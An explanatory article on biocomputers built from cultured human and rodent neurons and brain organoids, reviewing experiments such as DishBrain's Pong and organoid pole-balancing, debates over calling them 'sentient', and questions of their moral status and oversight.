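# Moral status and controllability of organoid and hybrid biological computing systems

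## How living neurons are used as computing hardware

A biocomputer is a device in which living neurons, joined to electronics, do part of the processing. (Engineers also use the word for computing with DNA or enzymes.) The neurons live in a dish on top of a chip that can stimulate them and record from them. Software translates between their electrical activity and a task, such as telling two handwritten digits apart, steering a simulated animal towards food, or, in a well-known 2022 experiment, moving the paddle in the video game Pong. Running such a device used to require a laboratory that could grow the cells and keep them alive. Companies now rent out access over the internet, so a group in Dresden can experiment on neurons in Melbourne.

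A biological neuron is silent most of the time and occasionally fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond, which may trigger other neurons or suppress them. It has little in common with the "neurons" of an artificial neural network, which are sums inside a program. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) cites an attempt to reproduce in software how one human pyramidal cell, a common excitatory cell of the cortex, turns input into output, which took an artificial network with five to eight hidden layers. The connections between biological neurons also grow stronger or weaker with use, a property called plasticity. This is much of the attraction for engineers, because the hardware changes itself in response to input and nobody has to calculate the changes, but it also makes these systems hard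 to configure and inspect.

### From blood or skin to neurons

Early experiments used neurons from rodent embryos. *Harnessing Intelligence from Brain Cells In Vitro* (Kagan, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) lists the drawbacks: such cultures typically last weeks and at best months, every batch requires killing animals, and rodent neurons differ somewhat from human ones. Most of its authors work at Cortical Labs, an Australian company that sells the human alternative, but the drawbacks are real.

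The alternative starts with blood or skin cells from an adult donor. Researchers reprogram these into induced pluripotent stem cells, which can turn into almost any cell type, and then turn those into neurons. The slower method imitates embryonic development by adding small molecules and growth factors in a set order. Blocking two signalling pathways produces neural stem cells, and the dose and timing of further chemicals determine whether these become neurons of the cortex, the hippocampus or some other region. A faster method makes the stem cells overexpress a gene such as NGN2, which turns them directly into neurons. This produces nearly a single cell type, and Kagan and colleagues doubt that such a culture reproduces the dynamics of real tissue, where several types interact.

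*Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), a project of Cortical Labs and Honda's European research institute, describes how long it takes to prepare a flat culture. The researchers grow cortical neurons from stem cells for 30 days, or hippocampal neurons for 40, and freeze them until needed. After thawing, they use only preparations in which more than 90 per cent of the cells are alive. For mixed cultures, they place 100,000 neurons of each type on a chip with a sticky protein coating, in some cases over a layer of astrocytes, the brain's support cells. The cells then mature and connect for another 60 days at body temperature, while the researchers change half the nutrient liquid three times a week. The whole process takes about three months before the first experiment.

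### Flat cultures, organoids and assembloids

Neurons in an ordinary flat culture form a layer and connect with whatever is within reach, whereas a neural organoid develops its own structure. *A nomenclature consensus for nervous system organoids and assembloids* (Pașca, Arlotta and colleagues, 2022) defines organoids as systems that emerge by self-organisation, include several cell types and show some of the architecture and function of an organ or part of one. Self-organisation is the main criterion, so a ball of fully formed neurons that were packed together and mostly stay in place is not an organoid.

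To grow one, a laboratory lets stem cells clump together and develop in three dimensions. *Human Brain Organoids*, a review of the methods, describes how Lancaster and colleagues embedded the young tissue in droplets of gel, as a scaffold, and moved the droplets to a spinning bioreactor so that nutrients reached the cells better. Without further chemical guidance the tissue becomes a mixture of regions, often with some cells that are not neural at all; with guidance it comes to resemble one region, such as the cortex or the retina. An assembloid combines organoids of different regions, say cortex and striatum, so that they grow together and connect. (Biologists also use the word for an organoid combined with another specialised cell type, such as immune cells.)

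Organoids have no working blood supply, so cells at the centre run short of oxygen and nutrients, and the tissue stays a few millimetres wide (Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Earp, 2025, *When to create embryos or organoids for research*). A second consensus paper, *A framework for neural organoids, assembloids and transplantation studies* (Pașca, Arlotta and colleagues, 2025), advises laboratories to report how much of the core has died. It adds that the more mature features of brain anatomy are generally absent, and that even the layers of the cortex are often hard to tell apart.

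According to *Brain Organoid Computing* (Talavera and Ulmann, 2025), current organoids contain up to about 100,000 cells, compared with roughly 100 billion in an adult human brain, and live for between 100 days and 15 months or more. By that count, an organoid has no more cells than a flat culture, but it differs in its architecture, its variety of cells and the time it has to mature.

Cell numbers for flat cultures are uncertain. Zhou and colleagues report 200,000 neurons per chip for the CL1, the device Cortical Labs sells. *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues, 2026) gives about 800,000 for the same device. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the same Dresden group, gives 8 million, which looks like a tenfold error. According to the survey,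 a CL1 culture works for up to six months.

### How the chip records and stimulates

The chip under the cells is a multielectrode array, a grid of small metal electrodes that can each detect voltage changes in the liquid around nearby neurons or pass a current into it. The CL1's array has 64 electrodes, 60 of them usable, on eight square millimetres. It samples the voltage 25,000 times a second, and a detection program marks a spike wherever the signal crosses a threshold. The output is a list of spikes, each with an electrode number and a time.

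To stimulate neurons, the electrode delivers a pulse of current that flows in one direction and then the other. Experimenters choose the pulse's strength (typically one to a few millionths of an ampere), its duration (40 to 160 millionths of a second) and how often it repeats.

With 800,000 neurons and 60 usable electrodes, there are more than 13,000 cells per electrode, and most of their activity goes unrecorded. Some electrodes also drift over time, and some pick up activity that obscures the other signals. Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues found that using such electrodes substantially reduced their system's accuracy. Coverage is worse in organoids because a flat array touches only the tissue resting on it. One commercial platform gives each organoid eight electrodes. Engineers are developing three-dimensional arrays to reach further into the tissue.

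### One turn of a closed loop

In a closed loop, the neurons' activity changes an environment, and the change comes back to them as stimulation. For example, Zhou and colleagues set a task in which a simulated animal on a six-by-six grid has to find food by smell. At each step it can go forward, turn left or turn right.

The state of the task is a single number from the smell sensor, *x*: −1 if the odour is strongest to the left, 0 if it is strongest straight ahead, +1 if it is strongest to the right or behind. The encoder, a piece of ordinary software, turns this number into a pulse rate:

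$$F(x) = F_{\min} + (F_{\max} - F_{\min})\,\frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

When the stimulation rate ranges from 4 to 40 pulses a second, food to the left gives a rate of 4, food ahead gives 22, and food to the right or behind gives 40. The array delivers each pulse simultaneously through a group of electrodes in the middle of the culture.

Activity spreads outwards through the connections the cells have made, while the array records spikes in three outer regions, one for each possible action. The decoder counts the spikes in each region and compares each count with that region's recent spontaneous activity. It then picks the action for the region with the largest increase, and the animal performs it.

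The array then delivers a training signal. If the move brought the animal to food or into a stronger smell, the signal is five short, regular bursts at 100 pulses a second. If the move brought no gain or ran the animal into a wall, the signal is random stimulation at irregular intervals, with each electrode having a one-in-three chance of being used. At the faster of the settings that worked well, reading the sensor and choosing an action takes two seconds, and the training signal takes another four. The next turn then begins with a new smell reading.

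Zhou and colleagues write the whole chain as

$$y_t = d\big(b_t(e(x_t))\big)$$

where *e* is the encoder, *d* the decoder and *b* the living tissue. Only *b* carries a time index here, because they hold the software fixed during a trial. The three outer regions also lie equally far from the centre, so the encoder cannot favour the right answer by itself. If the animal gets better at finding food over many turns, the improvement should come from changes in the cells.

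The usual rationale for training a network with random stimulation is the free energy principle, a theory that neural systems change to make their input less surprising. If bad moves bring unpredictable input and good moves bring predictable input, a network that reduces surprise will drift towards good moves. Researchers often call the two signals "punishment" and "reward", terms from reinforcement learning, where a reward is a number. In the digit experiment by Schottlender and colleagues, the "punishment" was 20 pulses over four seconds and the "reward" was 10 pulses in a tenth of a second. Both used the same current and pulse width, so each "punishment" pulse was no stronger than a "reward" pulse. Training signals can also be chemical, such as a dose of a neurotransmitter.

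### Reservoir computing

In reservoir computing, the experimenter sends an input into an untrained network of living neurons, records the complicated response, and trains only the software that reads it. The network transforms the input into many signals, and some weighted combination of them may be close to the wanted answer. If *r* is the list of spike counts from the electrodes and *W* is the matrix of weights, the output is *Wr*, and training changes only *W*.

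Cai and colleagues (2023) used a brain organoid as a reservoir for speech recognition and for predicting a chaotic equation. Talavera and Ulmann report that the organoid system needed four rounds of training on the prediction task to reach a level comparable to that of an LSTM, a type of conventional neural network, which needed 50 rounds to beat it. *From Neurons to Computation* (2025) applies the same approach to pattern recognition with cultured neurons. Plasticity, which closed-loop systems rely on, is mostly a nuisance in this set-up, because the trained weights no longer fit once the tissue changes.

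One experiment can combine the two approaches, which makes headline accuracies easy to misread. Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues shrank images of the digits 0 and 1 to 16 pixels and sent each pixel to its own electrode. They first stimulated the culture without feedback and trained a decoder on the responses. Then they froze the decoder and switched on feedback to train the cells. In the best pairing of encoder and decoder, accuracy rose from 91.9 to 95.6 per cent, so nearly all of it came from the trained decoder before any feedback. In every other pairing, the best session got worse once feedback began. The gain is weak evidence that the cells learned, also because the experiment used only one culture and the best pairing had 55 sessions in which to produce its top result, while all the others together had 13.

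The Dresden survey uses the term "synthetic biological intelligence" only for closed-loop systems and classifies reservoirs as wetware computing, a broader category. Other authors use the term more loosely.

### What counts as a hybrid

Most of the systems now in use are flat cultures on a chip. Others put an organoid on the chip, which provides richer tissue but makes it harder to access. When the cells control a robot, they stay in their dish at body temperature, the decoder's output drives wheels or an arm, and real sensors replace the simulated smell. According to the survey by Schottlender and colleagues, the first such link, in 2000, joined neurons from a lamprey to a small mobile robot. Later, in an art project called MEART, rat neurons in a dish moved pens over paper, and a camera filmed the drawing and fed the picture back to the neurons as stimulation.

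Neuromorphic chips and brain–machine interfaces are related technologies but fall outside the scope of this section. Neuromorphic chips imitate spiking neurons in silicon and contain no living cells. Brain–machine interfaces use similar electrodes, but in a living person or animal, whose moral status is much less in doubt.

### Intelligence, sentience and moral status

Consciousness means having any subjective experience. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, a quality called valence. A creature that saw a dim grey light but felt nothing good or bad would be conscious but not sentient. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others have duties to it. Someone who destroys a rented neuron culture violates a duty to its owner, but this doesn't settle whether they also had a duty to the culture.

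Scientists in the field do not always use "sentience" as defined above. The 2022 paper on the Pong experiment used it in its title to mean something close to adaptive responsiveness. Talavera and Ulmann repeat that cultures have a basic form of sentience but add that this does not amount to consciousness, a combination that the definitions above rule out. Pașca and colleagues reject the terms "mini-brain" and "brain-in-a-dish", and they ask researchers to describe what the cells do instead of inferring that an organoid learns or is sentient. In their example, a retinal organoid's cells respond to light, but researchers should not conclude that the organoid sees.

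Performance on a task is weak evidence for or against sentience. Zhou and colleagues also trained a conventional program with a hidden layer of eight artificial neurons to find the food, and it learned the task, though more slowly. Hardly anyone thinks that program can suffer. A newborn baby would fail at most of what these cultures do, yet newborns feel pain. Doctors once believed they didn't, a mistake that Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite as a warning against confidence on such questions.

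A being can also have moral status without being sentient, depending on what one thinks moral status is based on. People who agree about what a culture feels could therefore still disagree about what they owe it. Porsdam Mann and colleagues base moral status on capacities such as consciousness, sentience, rationality and the ability to have preferences. Since these capacities come in degrees, moral status may too, and a being with a little of them would have partial moral status. Others base it on belonging to the human species, or on the potential to become a person. On either of those views, an early embryo can have moral status even though it feels nothing. An organoid has human cells but almost none of the embryo's potential, so it may have moral status on the first of these views but not on the second.

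Deciding what people owe a biocomputer would still leave two practical questions. The first is whether people can control such a system. Experimenters choose the encoder, the decoder and the training signal, but the neural connections between the encoder and decoder change on their own, and nobody can currently read or set them directly. The second is who should oversee the work, since a biocomputer is both human tissue, for which stem-cell research guidelines exist, and a machine that learns to act.

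## Experiments in which cultured neurons play games and balance poles

In 2001 Goded Shahaf and Shimon Marom tried to teach cultured rat cortical neurons a single response. They stimulated a culture with slow pulses until a chosen electrode recorded the desired activity, then stopped. Over repeated rounds, the cultures tended to produce that activity sooner. Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues, in *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, recount how later researchers formalised the idea as "learning by stimulation avoidance", in which a network keeps the activity patterns that make the stimulation stop.

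Other groups connected neurons to machines. In the lamprey experiment of 2000, Mussa-Ivaldi and colleagues altered the sensors on one side of the robot, and the brainstem tissue tended to compensate over time, though nobody had given it a goal or training signal. A few years later, a group led by Thomas DeMarse linked rat neurons to a flight simulator, where the culture's responses corrected a simulated aircraft's pitch and roll. But neurons can control a machine without learning. Chao, Bakkum and Potter point out in *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior* that some earlier cultures steered artificial animals around obstacles or towards objects through fixed responses.

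The review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* describes a simulated network that learned to move an artificial animal into a target area and keep it there. The network learned only if different stimuli evoked clearly different responses and if connections changed according to the relative timing of spikes. It also needed random background stimulation to keep spontaneous bursts from disrupting the changes made by training. Bakkum and colleagues then applied the method to living cultures and trained them towards a goal. They found that different training patterns worked at different times, which also mattered in the pole-balancing experiment described below.

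### DishBrain

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes the Cortical Labs experiment that made the field famous. The researchers connected flat cultures of neurons to a one-player version of Pong and called the system DishBrain. Some cultures came from the cortex of mouse embryos, with about 800,000 cells on each chip, and others from human stem cells, mostly with about a million.

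Eight electrodes delivered the input. The choice of electrode encoded the ball's position relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate encoded the ball's distance, from 4 pulses a second at the far wall to 40 at the paddle's side. Every hundredth of a second, the decoder counted spikes in two sets of "motor" regions elsewhere on the chip. The paddle moved up when one set was more active and down when the other was. The decoder had no trained weights, but it rescaled the two counts because the paddle otherwise moved rapidly in one direction when a culture's activity was uneven.

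After a hit, all eight electrodes fired together at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second, and play continued. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of pulses at random electrodes and random times, at twice the voltage. Play then paused for four seconds before the ball restarted in a random direction.

An electrode array can easily register its own stimulation as a spike, which made chips without any cells seem to play too well in the pilot studies. The researchers eventually made the software ignore all motor activity whenever it sent a stimulation command. They also interleaved the motor regions so that a pulse spreading passively across the chip would not move the paddle in the right direction.

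The main experiment comprised 399 sessions of 20 minutes: 101 with mouse cultures, 138 with human cultures and 160 controls. In 80 of the control sessions the chip held only nutrient liquid, in 38 random noise drove the paddle in software, and in 42 a live culture controlled the paddle without information about the ball. The main measure was average rally length, the number of hits before a miss. It rose significantly from the first five minutes to the remaining fifteen in both kinds of neural culture and in none of the controls. Human kidney cells, which are electrically inactive, didn't improve either.

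It is harder to tell how much better the cultures played, because Kagan and colleagues print test statistics in their text (*t* = 6.15 for mouse cells, 10.44 for human cells) but give mean rally lengths only in plots and the supplement. Dividing each *t* by the square root of the number of sessions gives a gain of about 0.6 standard deviations for mouse cells and 0.9 for human cells, which are conventionally considered medium and large effects. However, these figures measure how consistent the improvement was across sessions, so an average gain of a fraction of a hit could produce them. The researchers counted any rally of more than three hits as "long", which suggests that most rallies were short.

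In the first five minutes, the human cultures played worse than the mouse cultures, the cell-free chips and the random noise, so part of their gain was a recovery from unusually bad play. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the cells may have been exploring, but they offer no independent evidence of this. The comparison in the last fifteen minutes is more informative. In that period, both human and mouse cultures had longer average rallies than every control group. Results on other measures were less consistent. Mouse cultures did not miss the opening ball significantly less often than cell-free chips, and human cultures did not have significantly more long rallies than cell-free chips or resting cultures.

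There are two reasons for caution about these results. The 138 human sessions came from only 11 cultures and the 101 mouse sessions from 9, and the reported *p*-values appear to be from a test that treats every session as independent. The researchers also did not randomise the experiments or blind the experimenters to the conditions, arguing that experimenters could not influence the outcome.

The researchers did rule out some simple explanations. The random-noise controls moved the paddle most but played no better than the other controls, so the improvement was not just a matter of stimulation moving the paddle more and hitting more balls by luck. Average activity stayed level through the session, so the cells were not simply firing more. Its pattern did change, with the two motor regions firing separately more often during play than at rest, as steering requires. The correlation between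 the two regions also fell during the first five minutes, but time explained only 1.3 per cent of the variation, a very small effect that was statistically significant because of the large number of measurements.

### The free energy principle and the silent condition

Kagan and colleagues used random pulses to teach a culture to hit a ball, a design they derived from the free energy principle. The neuroscientist Karl Friston, one of the paper's authors, developed this theory, which holds that any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it had a statistical model of the causes of its input. The "surprise" of an input *o* is −ln *p*(*o*), where *p*(*o*) is the probability that the model gives it. An input with a probability of one half has a surprise of about 0.7, and one with a probability of one in a hundred has a surprise of about 4.6.

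A system usually cannot compute surprise directly, because it would have to add up every possible hidden cause *s* of the input. The theory therefore uses a quantity called variational free energy:

$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\big] - \ln p(o)$$

Here *q*(*s*) is the system's current estimate of the hidden causes, and the first term measures how far this estimate is from the best one given the input. That term is never negative, so *F* is never smaller than the surprise, and a system that keeps *F* low also keeps surprise low. It can lower *F* by improving its estimate or by acting on the world to make the input more predictable. The second is called active inference. "Belief" and "surprise" are technical terms here and do not imply experience.

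DishBrain delivered regular pulses after a hit and random ones after a miss, on the theory that neurons act to avoid unpredictable input. The researchers measured the entropy, or average surprise, of the culture's responses. They expected entropy to be lower during play and to rise after random stimulation, and both happened. The second result is weak support for the theory, because random pulses would make the responses of almost any excitable network more varied, whether or not the network acted to avoid them.

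Kagan and colleagues ran a harder test of the theory in a follow-up experiment of 486 sessions. They compared the original feedback with two alternatives over three days, with three sessions a day.

| Condition | After a hit | After a miss | Response entropy after a miss | Rally length during the session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Short regular burst | Random pulses, then a restart in a random direction | Rose | Rose |
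| Silent | No extra signal | No stimulation for the same time, then a random restart | Rose to a higher level than with random pulses | No significant rise, but longer rallies than with no feedback |
| No feedback | No extra signal | Ball bounces off the wall and play continues | No significant change | No significant rise |

Only the cultures given stimulation improved significantly over the session, even though silence raised entropy more. If cultures learn to avoid whatever makes their activity more disordered, those given silence should have improved more.

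In reply, Kagan and colleagues distinguish the entropy of the response from that of the input. Random pulses are the least predictable input, followed by a silent pause with a random restart, and then by a ball that keeps bouncing by fixed rules. This order matches how well the three groups played. They add that entropy alone is too simple a measure, because active inference concerns the surprise a system *expects* from an action. They call their results supportive but "not conclusive".

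This reply preserves the theory but weakens the earlier entropy measurements as evidence for it. If response entropy can rise without driving learning, then its rise after random pulses is little help in explaining why those pulses worked. The measurement may also be flawed. The researchers divided entropy by the number of spikes, so if a culture fires less during silence, the figure can rise simply because the divisor is smaller.

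A more mundane explanation for the weak result in the silent condition is that this condition removed the burst after a hit as well as the pulses after a miss. High-frequency stimulation is a standard way to strengthen connections between neurons. The burst may have stabilised whatever connections had just produced a hit, while the strong random pulses disrupted those that had produced a miss. Kagan and colleagues mention this possibility and regard it as a potential mechanism behind the free energy account, but it could be true even if the free energy principle explained nothing further. A cleaner test would follow each miss with four seconds of equally strong but regular pulses. If unpredictability is what matters, learning should weaken or disappear.

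The comparison does support a more modest claim, that the consequences of hitting and missing the ball affected whether the cultures improved, whatever the reason. The no-feedback cultures received the same kind of information about the ball as the others but did not improve, so that information was not enough.

### A gel that improves at Pong

Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi (2024), at the University of Reading, reported in *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory* that a material with no cells improved at Pong. The material was polyacrylamide, a soft, water-filled polymer containing ions. An electric field draws the ions towards it, and when the field is switched off they drift back much more slowly. In a preliminary test, the current at one spot rose from 2 to 2.4 milliamperes during stimulation. It dropped when the field stopped but resumed at 2.4 on the next stimulation,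 because the ions had largely stayed where they were. The material has memory in the sense that past input affects its present response.

The researchers divided the Pong field into six regions and applied a voltage to the matching part of the gel whenever the ball entered one. They measured the current at three heights, fitted a curve through the values and placed the paddle at the curve's peak. In 21 runs, average rally length rose from 4.3 to a maximum of 5.1 over about half an hour. In the middle of the field, where the paddle performed worst, the hit rate rose from 50 to 60 per cent. The gel received no "reward" or "punishment". When the researchers scrambled the connections between gel and game, or cut off the stimulation, rallies were much shorter and did not get longer over time.

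Much of the gel's performance came from the decoder. When the ball is in the upper part of the field, ions gather in the upper part of the gel and raise the current there, and the decoder moves the paddle to wherever the current is highest. The set-up therefore follows the ball by design, and the gel's slow memory averages over the ball's past positions. DishBrain's interleaved motor regions were meant to prevent such a direct path from input to correct output. Kagan and colleagues also ran the game on chips that held only nutrient liquid, which is also full of mobile ions, and those did not improve. So the gel probably doesn't show what happened in DishBrain. The rally lengths of the two systems aren't comparable either, because the gel's paddle covered a third of the field and the games differed in other ways.

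The gel experiment shows that a system can get better at Pong in a closed loop, with a statistically significant result and controls that did not improve, without neurons or training. Robbins and colleagues cite it as a reason to choose controls carefully. It also complicates explanations based on free energy. Strong and colleagues describe the gel as minimising free energy, mainly the thermodynamic kind that drives ions through a material, and draw a parallel with neural cultures. A description that fits both a gel and a brain can't by itself explain what is special about neurons. Physics World's *Electro-active material learns to play Pong* reports that the researchers argue the gel represents a different type of "intelligence". Strong hopes the work will help find the minimum system for tasks that need memory and improvement over time.

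### The dispute over "intelligence" and "sentience"

The loudest criticism of DishBrain concerned its vocabulary. The paper concluded that a single layer of neurons could display "intelligent and sentient behavior". In March 2023 *Neuron*, the journal that had published it, printed a letter of protest titled *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). Two of its thirty authors wrote it, and the others commented and signed. The letter described a widespread negative reaction among scientists, defended that reaction as legitimate and challenged the paper's central claim.

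Others had objected when the paper came out. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, the neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones called the work "super cool" but said that the dishes showed simple circuit responses, not intelligence of the science-fiction kind. The results did not surprise her, since networks in the brain also adapt to their input. The NESS (2022), a sceptics' website, objected even to the claim that the cells played Pong. The cells received pulses at varying places and rates, and the experimenters interpreted the resulting activity as paddle movements. They could have displayed the same signals as hundreds of other games.

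The signals sent to the culture could stand for something other than a game, but this weakens the result less than it seems to. The same is true of the signals a person receives when steering by instruments. Whether the culture's improvement is real doesn't depend on what the screen shows, as long as the connection between activity and feedback stays the same. However, the picture of a paddle and ball encourages viewers to imagine that the culture sees a ball and wants to hit it, and nothing in the experiment supports this.

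In *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023), Kagan, Razi and colleagues based their reply mainly on definitions. The original paper had defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They said they had meant the word to be deflationary, in keeping with the free energy literature, which gives everyday terms narrow mathematical meanings. For intelligence, they cited a collection of 71 definitions, many of which fitted their use. They also denied having courted publicity and reported that less than 9 per cent of the response to their work had been negative. They conceded that their introduction had left out earlier work that Balci and colleagues identified, and that papers like theirs should include glossaries until the field agrees on its terms.

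Kagan and colleagues' definition of "sentience" is too broad, even if authors are free to define words in unusual ways. The Reading gel would arguably count as sentient too, since it responds to stimulation and its internal state adapts. Readers of the full paper could find the definition, but most people who saw the word in the title will have understood it as the capacity to feel. The share of positive reactions is not evidence against this, since people may have been enthusiastic because they misunderstood. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth avoids "sentience" because the word is prone to confusion, and cites Kagan and colleagues' usage as an example.

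The dispute left the measurements untouched. Someone could reject both words and still accept that the cultures' rallies got longer.

### Balancing a pole

In the second major experiment, Robbins and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, grew cortical organoids from mouse stem cells and gave them a different task, the cart-pole problem, which is a standard exercise in control engineering. A virtual cart moves left or right to keep a hinged pole upright, and the attempt ends when the pole leans more than 16 degrees. Small errors grow quickly, so the controller has to keep correcting them. The team posted the results as a preprint in December 2024 and published them in *Cell Reports* in 2026.

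The Santa Cruz group chose individual neurons for each role, whereas the DishBrain researchers had used fixed regions. They first recorded the organoid's spontaneous activity to locate neurons. Then they sent 50 pulses to each one and noted which others responded within 18 milliseconds, a sign of a fairly direct connection. Using these results, they picked two neurons to receive the pole's angle as a pulse rate and two whose firing would push the cart. They preferred pairs with strong connections from input to output. They used another 5 to 12 neurons only for training.

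The organoid received no training signal while it was balancing the pole. After an attempt ended, the software compared the average time of the last five attempts with that of the last twenty. If the recent average was lower, it could deliver about 300 thousandths of a second of rapid pulses to some of the training neurons. There were three conditions:

- with no training, the software sent nothing
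- with random training, it stimulated five training neurons chosen at random
- with adaptive training, it stimulated a pair of neurons chosen by a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which kept a running score of how much performance had improved after each pair's earlier use

In an experiment that alternated the three conditions, one organoid's balancing time rose from a baseline of about 10 seconds to more than 60 seconds during adaptive training. To judge the overall results, the researchers divided the work into cycles of typically 15 minutes, separated by 45 minutes of rest. They called a cycle proficient if the 90th percentile of its balancing times exceeded 20.5 seconds, a threshold taken from the top 1 per cent of results achieved by the best of several random software controllers.

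UC Santa Cruz's announcement, *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task*, gives a "winning" rate of 46 per cent for adaptive training and 4.5 per cent for random training. The preprint also gives figures of 22.8 per cent for adaptive training and 4.4 per cent for random training. Both sets of figures are correct because they describe different experiments. The numbers of proficient cycles below are derived from the preprint's percentages.

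| Training | Cycles | Proficient cycles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 3 | 2.3% |
| Random | 68 | 3 | 4.4% |
| Adaptive, alternating with other conditions | 92 | 21 | 22.8% |
| Adaptive only | 141 | 64 | 45.4% |

The published 46 per cent refers to the last row, and one more proficient cycle would account for the difference. ScienceAlert's *Scientists grew mini brains then trained them to solve an engineering problem* also gives 46 per cent for continuous adaptive training, with 4.4 per cent for random training and 2.3 per cent for no training. *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids* (Robbins, 2025), the data deposited for the published paper, covers 432 cycles, the same as the table's total, but lists 19 organoids where the preprint had 16.

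The fairer comparison is 22.8 against 4.4 per cent, a fivefold difference, because those cycles came from experiments in which organoids switched between conditions. The tenfold difference in the announcement compares results from two series of experiments, and the researchers ran the later series because adaptive training had already done well. Uninterrupted training may work better, but the later series may also have had better organoids or better-chosen neurons. The "winning" rate of 46 per cent is the share of cycles that were proficient, not the share of attempts that succeeded. In a proficient cycle, as few as one attempt in ten may have lasted longer than 20.5 seconds.

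The fivefold difference may not be due solely to how the software chose which neurons to stimulate, because random training stimulated five neurons at a time and adaptive training only two. Stimulating random pairs would have been the natural control. Before training started, the researchers also picked other input and output neurons if an organoid never balanced the pole for 10 seconds in its first cycle, so the results describe promising circuits and not organoids in general. The strength of the direct connections explained about 45 per cent of the variation in best performance across experiments.

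The algorithm also learned, since it worked out which pairs of neurons to stimulate, and Robbins describes it as an artificial coach. But it never moved the cart and had no influence while the pole was being balanced, so any improvement in balancing had to come from a change in the tissue, though perhaps only a temporary one. This resembles the training of an artificial network, where a separate procedure adjusts the connections and the network then performs alone. Here, though, the procedure could only stimulate the tissue and measure the result.

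How much the organoids improved depended on which stimulation they received. Training pairs that helped at one time could worsen performance at another, as Bakkum and colleagues had found in flat cultures. Performance also drifted over several hours with no clear trend, which suggests that slow changes in the state of the tissue affected how well training worked. Some of what looks like learning may therefore be the algorithm finding a pattern that temporarily puts the organoid into a favourable state.

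### How much the cells learn

In everyday use, learning means a lasting change. UC Santa Cruz reports that the organoids' performance returned to baseline after the 45-minute rest. DishBrain's cultures also improved within sessions, but over three days of testing Kagan and colleagues found no robust improvement from one session to the next, and the cells seemed to relearn the task each time.

Both teams attribute the lack of retention to the tissue. Kagan and colleagues note that cortical cells do not specialise in long-term memory. David Haussler, a leader of the Santa Cruz group, expects that lasting improvement will probably require organoids with several of the brain regions that animals use for learning, though he adds "We'll see." These are reasonable guesses, but the lack of retention also leaves it unclear what mechanism produced the improvement. Robbins and colleagues name two candidates: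 lasting changes in connections, which depend on the timing of spikes, and short-term facilitation, in which a recently used connection briefly transmits more strongly. Short-term facilitation is closer to the gel's lingering ions than to learning a skill.

Keith Hengen, a biologist at Washington University in St. Louis who did not take part in the study, is more positive and concludes that the capacity for adaptive computation belongs to cortical tissue itself. He reasons that feedback pushed the organoids towards solving a control problem even though they had no dopamine (a chemical that carries reward signals in the brain), no body and no goals. The evidence fits his conclusion if "adaptive" means a change within minutes that depends on the feedback. Saying that the tissue pursued the goal would go too far, because in both experiments the goal existed in the software that controlled which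 signals the tissue received and when.

Supporters also argue that living neurons learn from less experience than artificial ones. Researchers at Cortical Labs later compared DishBrain's cultures with standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn a game by trial and error using large artificial networks. The algorithms improved less than the cultures when given only about as much play as a culture gets in one session. This comparison measures sample efficiency, or improvement per game played, at the very start of training, when the algorithms have barely begun to change. With more practice, they play far better than the cultures. Google DeepMind's algorithms had mastered Pong years before DishBrain, as Scientific American noted in its 2022 report on the system. The cultures have not been shown to keep improving with practice, and if they start afresh every session, they lose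 most of the benefit of learning quickly.

Later projects have used Braille letters, grid worlds and the game Doom, but a harder task would not settle what happens in the tissue. A better test would replay to one culture the exact stimulation that another received while playing. Both would get the same pulses, but only the player's would depend on its own activity. If only the player improved, the improvement would have to come from the link between its activity and the stimulation that followed. Kagan and colleagues recommend experiments with stimulation decoupled from the game, and with longer delays between the cells' activity and its effect.

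## The case for building them and studying the ethics alongside

The people who build biocomputers mostly accept that today's cultures learn simple tasks at best and soon lose what they learned. They think the systems are worth developing anyway, because neurons in brains can do so much with little power and data. They also argue that researchers should study the ethics now, while the cultures are still simple.

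### The organoid intelligence programme

The best-known programme is at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, where Thomas Hartung and Lena Smirnova work at a centre that develops alternatives to animal testing. Forty-three scientists, ethicists and engineers signed *The Baltimore declaration toward the exploration of organoid intelligence* (Hartung, Smirnova and colleagues, 2023) after an online workshop in February 2022. It calls on researchers to explore human brain organoids, both to understand the brain and as a basis for new kinds of computing. It also asks them to watch for any sign that organoids could develop forms of consciousness and to "mitigate and safeguard against this". Some signatories disclose a commercial stake. Hartung receives royalties on an organoid patent, and Brett Kagan is an employee and shareholder of Cortical Labs.

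Smirnova, Caffo and colleagues published the research plan, *Organoid intelligence (OI)* (2023), on the same day. They propose to grow organoids from fewer than 100,000 cells to about 10 million. Nutrients diffuse only about 0.3 millimetres into the tissue, so larger organoids would need tiny channels to carry liquid through them. The researchers would surround each organoid with a flexible shell of electrodes, modelled on the caps used to record brain waves. They would adjust the growth conditions until 10 to 30 per cent of the neurons respond to input by switching on genes involved in forming memories. They would then train the organoids through feedback, and eventually link them to sensors and to retinal organoids.

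Kagan, a co-author of the plan, prefers the term "synthetic biological intelligence", which also covers flat cell cultures. In the editorial *Intersection between the biological and digital* (2025), Barros, Kagan and other leaders of both camps treat organoid intelligence as a subset of synthetic biological intelligence.

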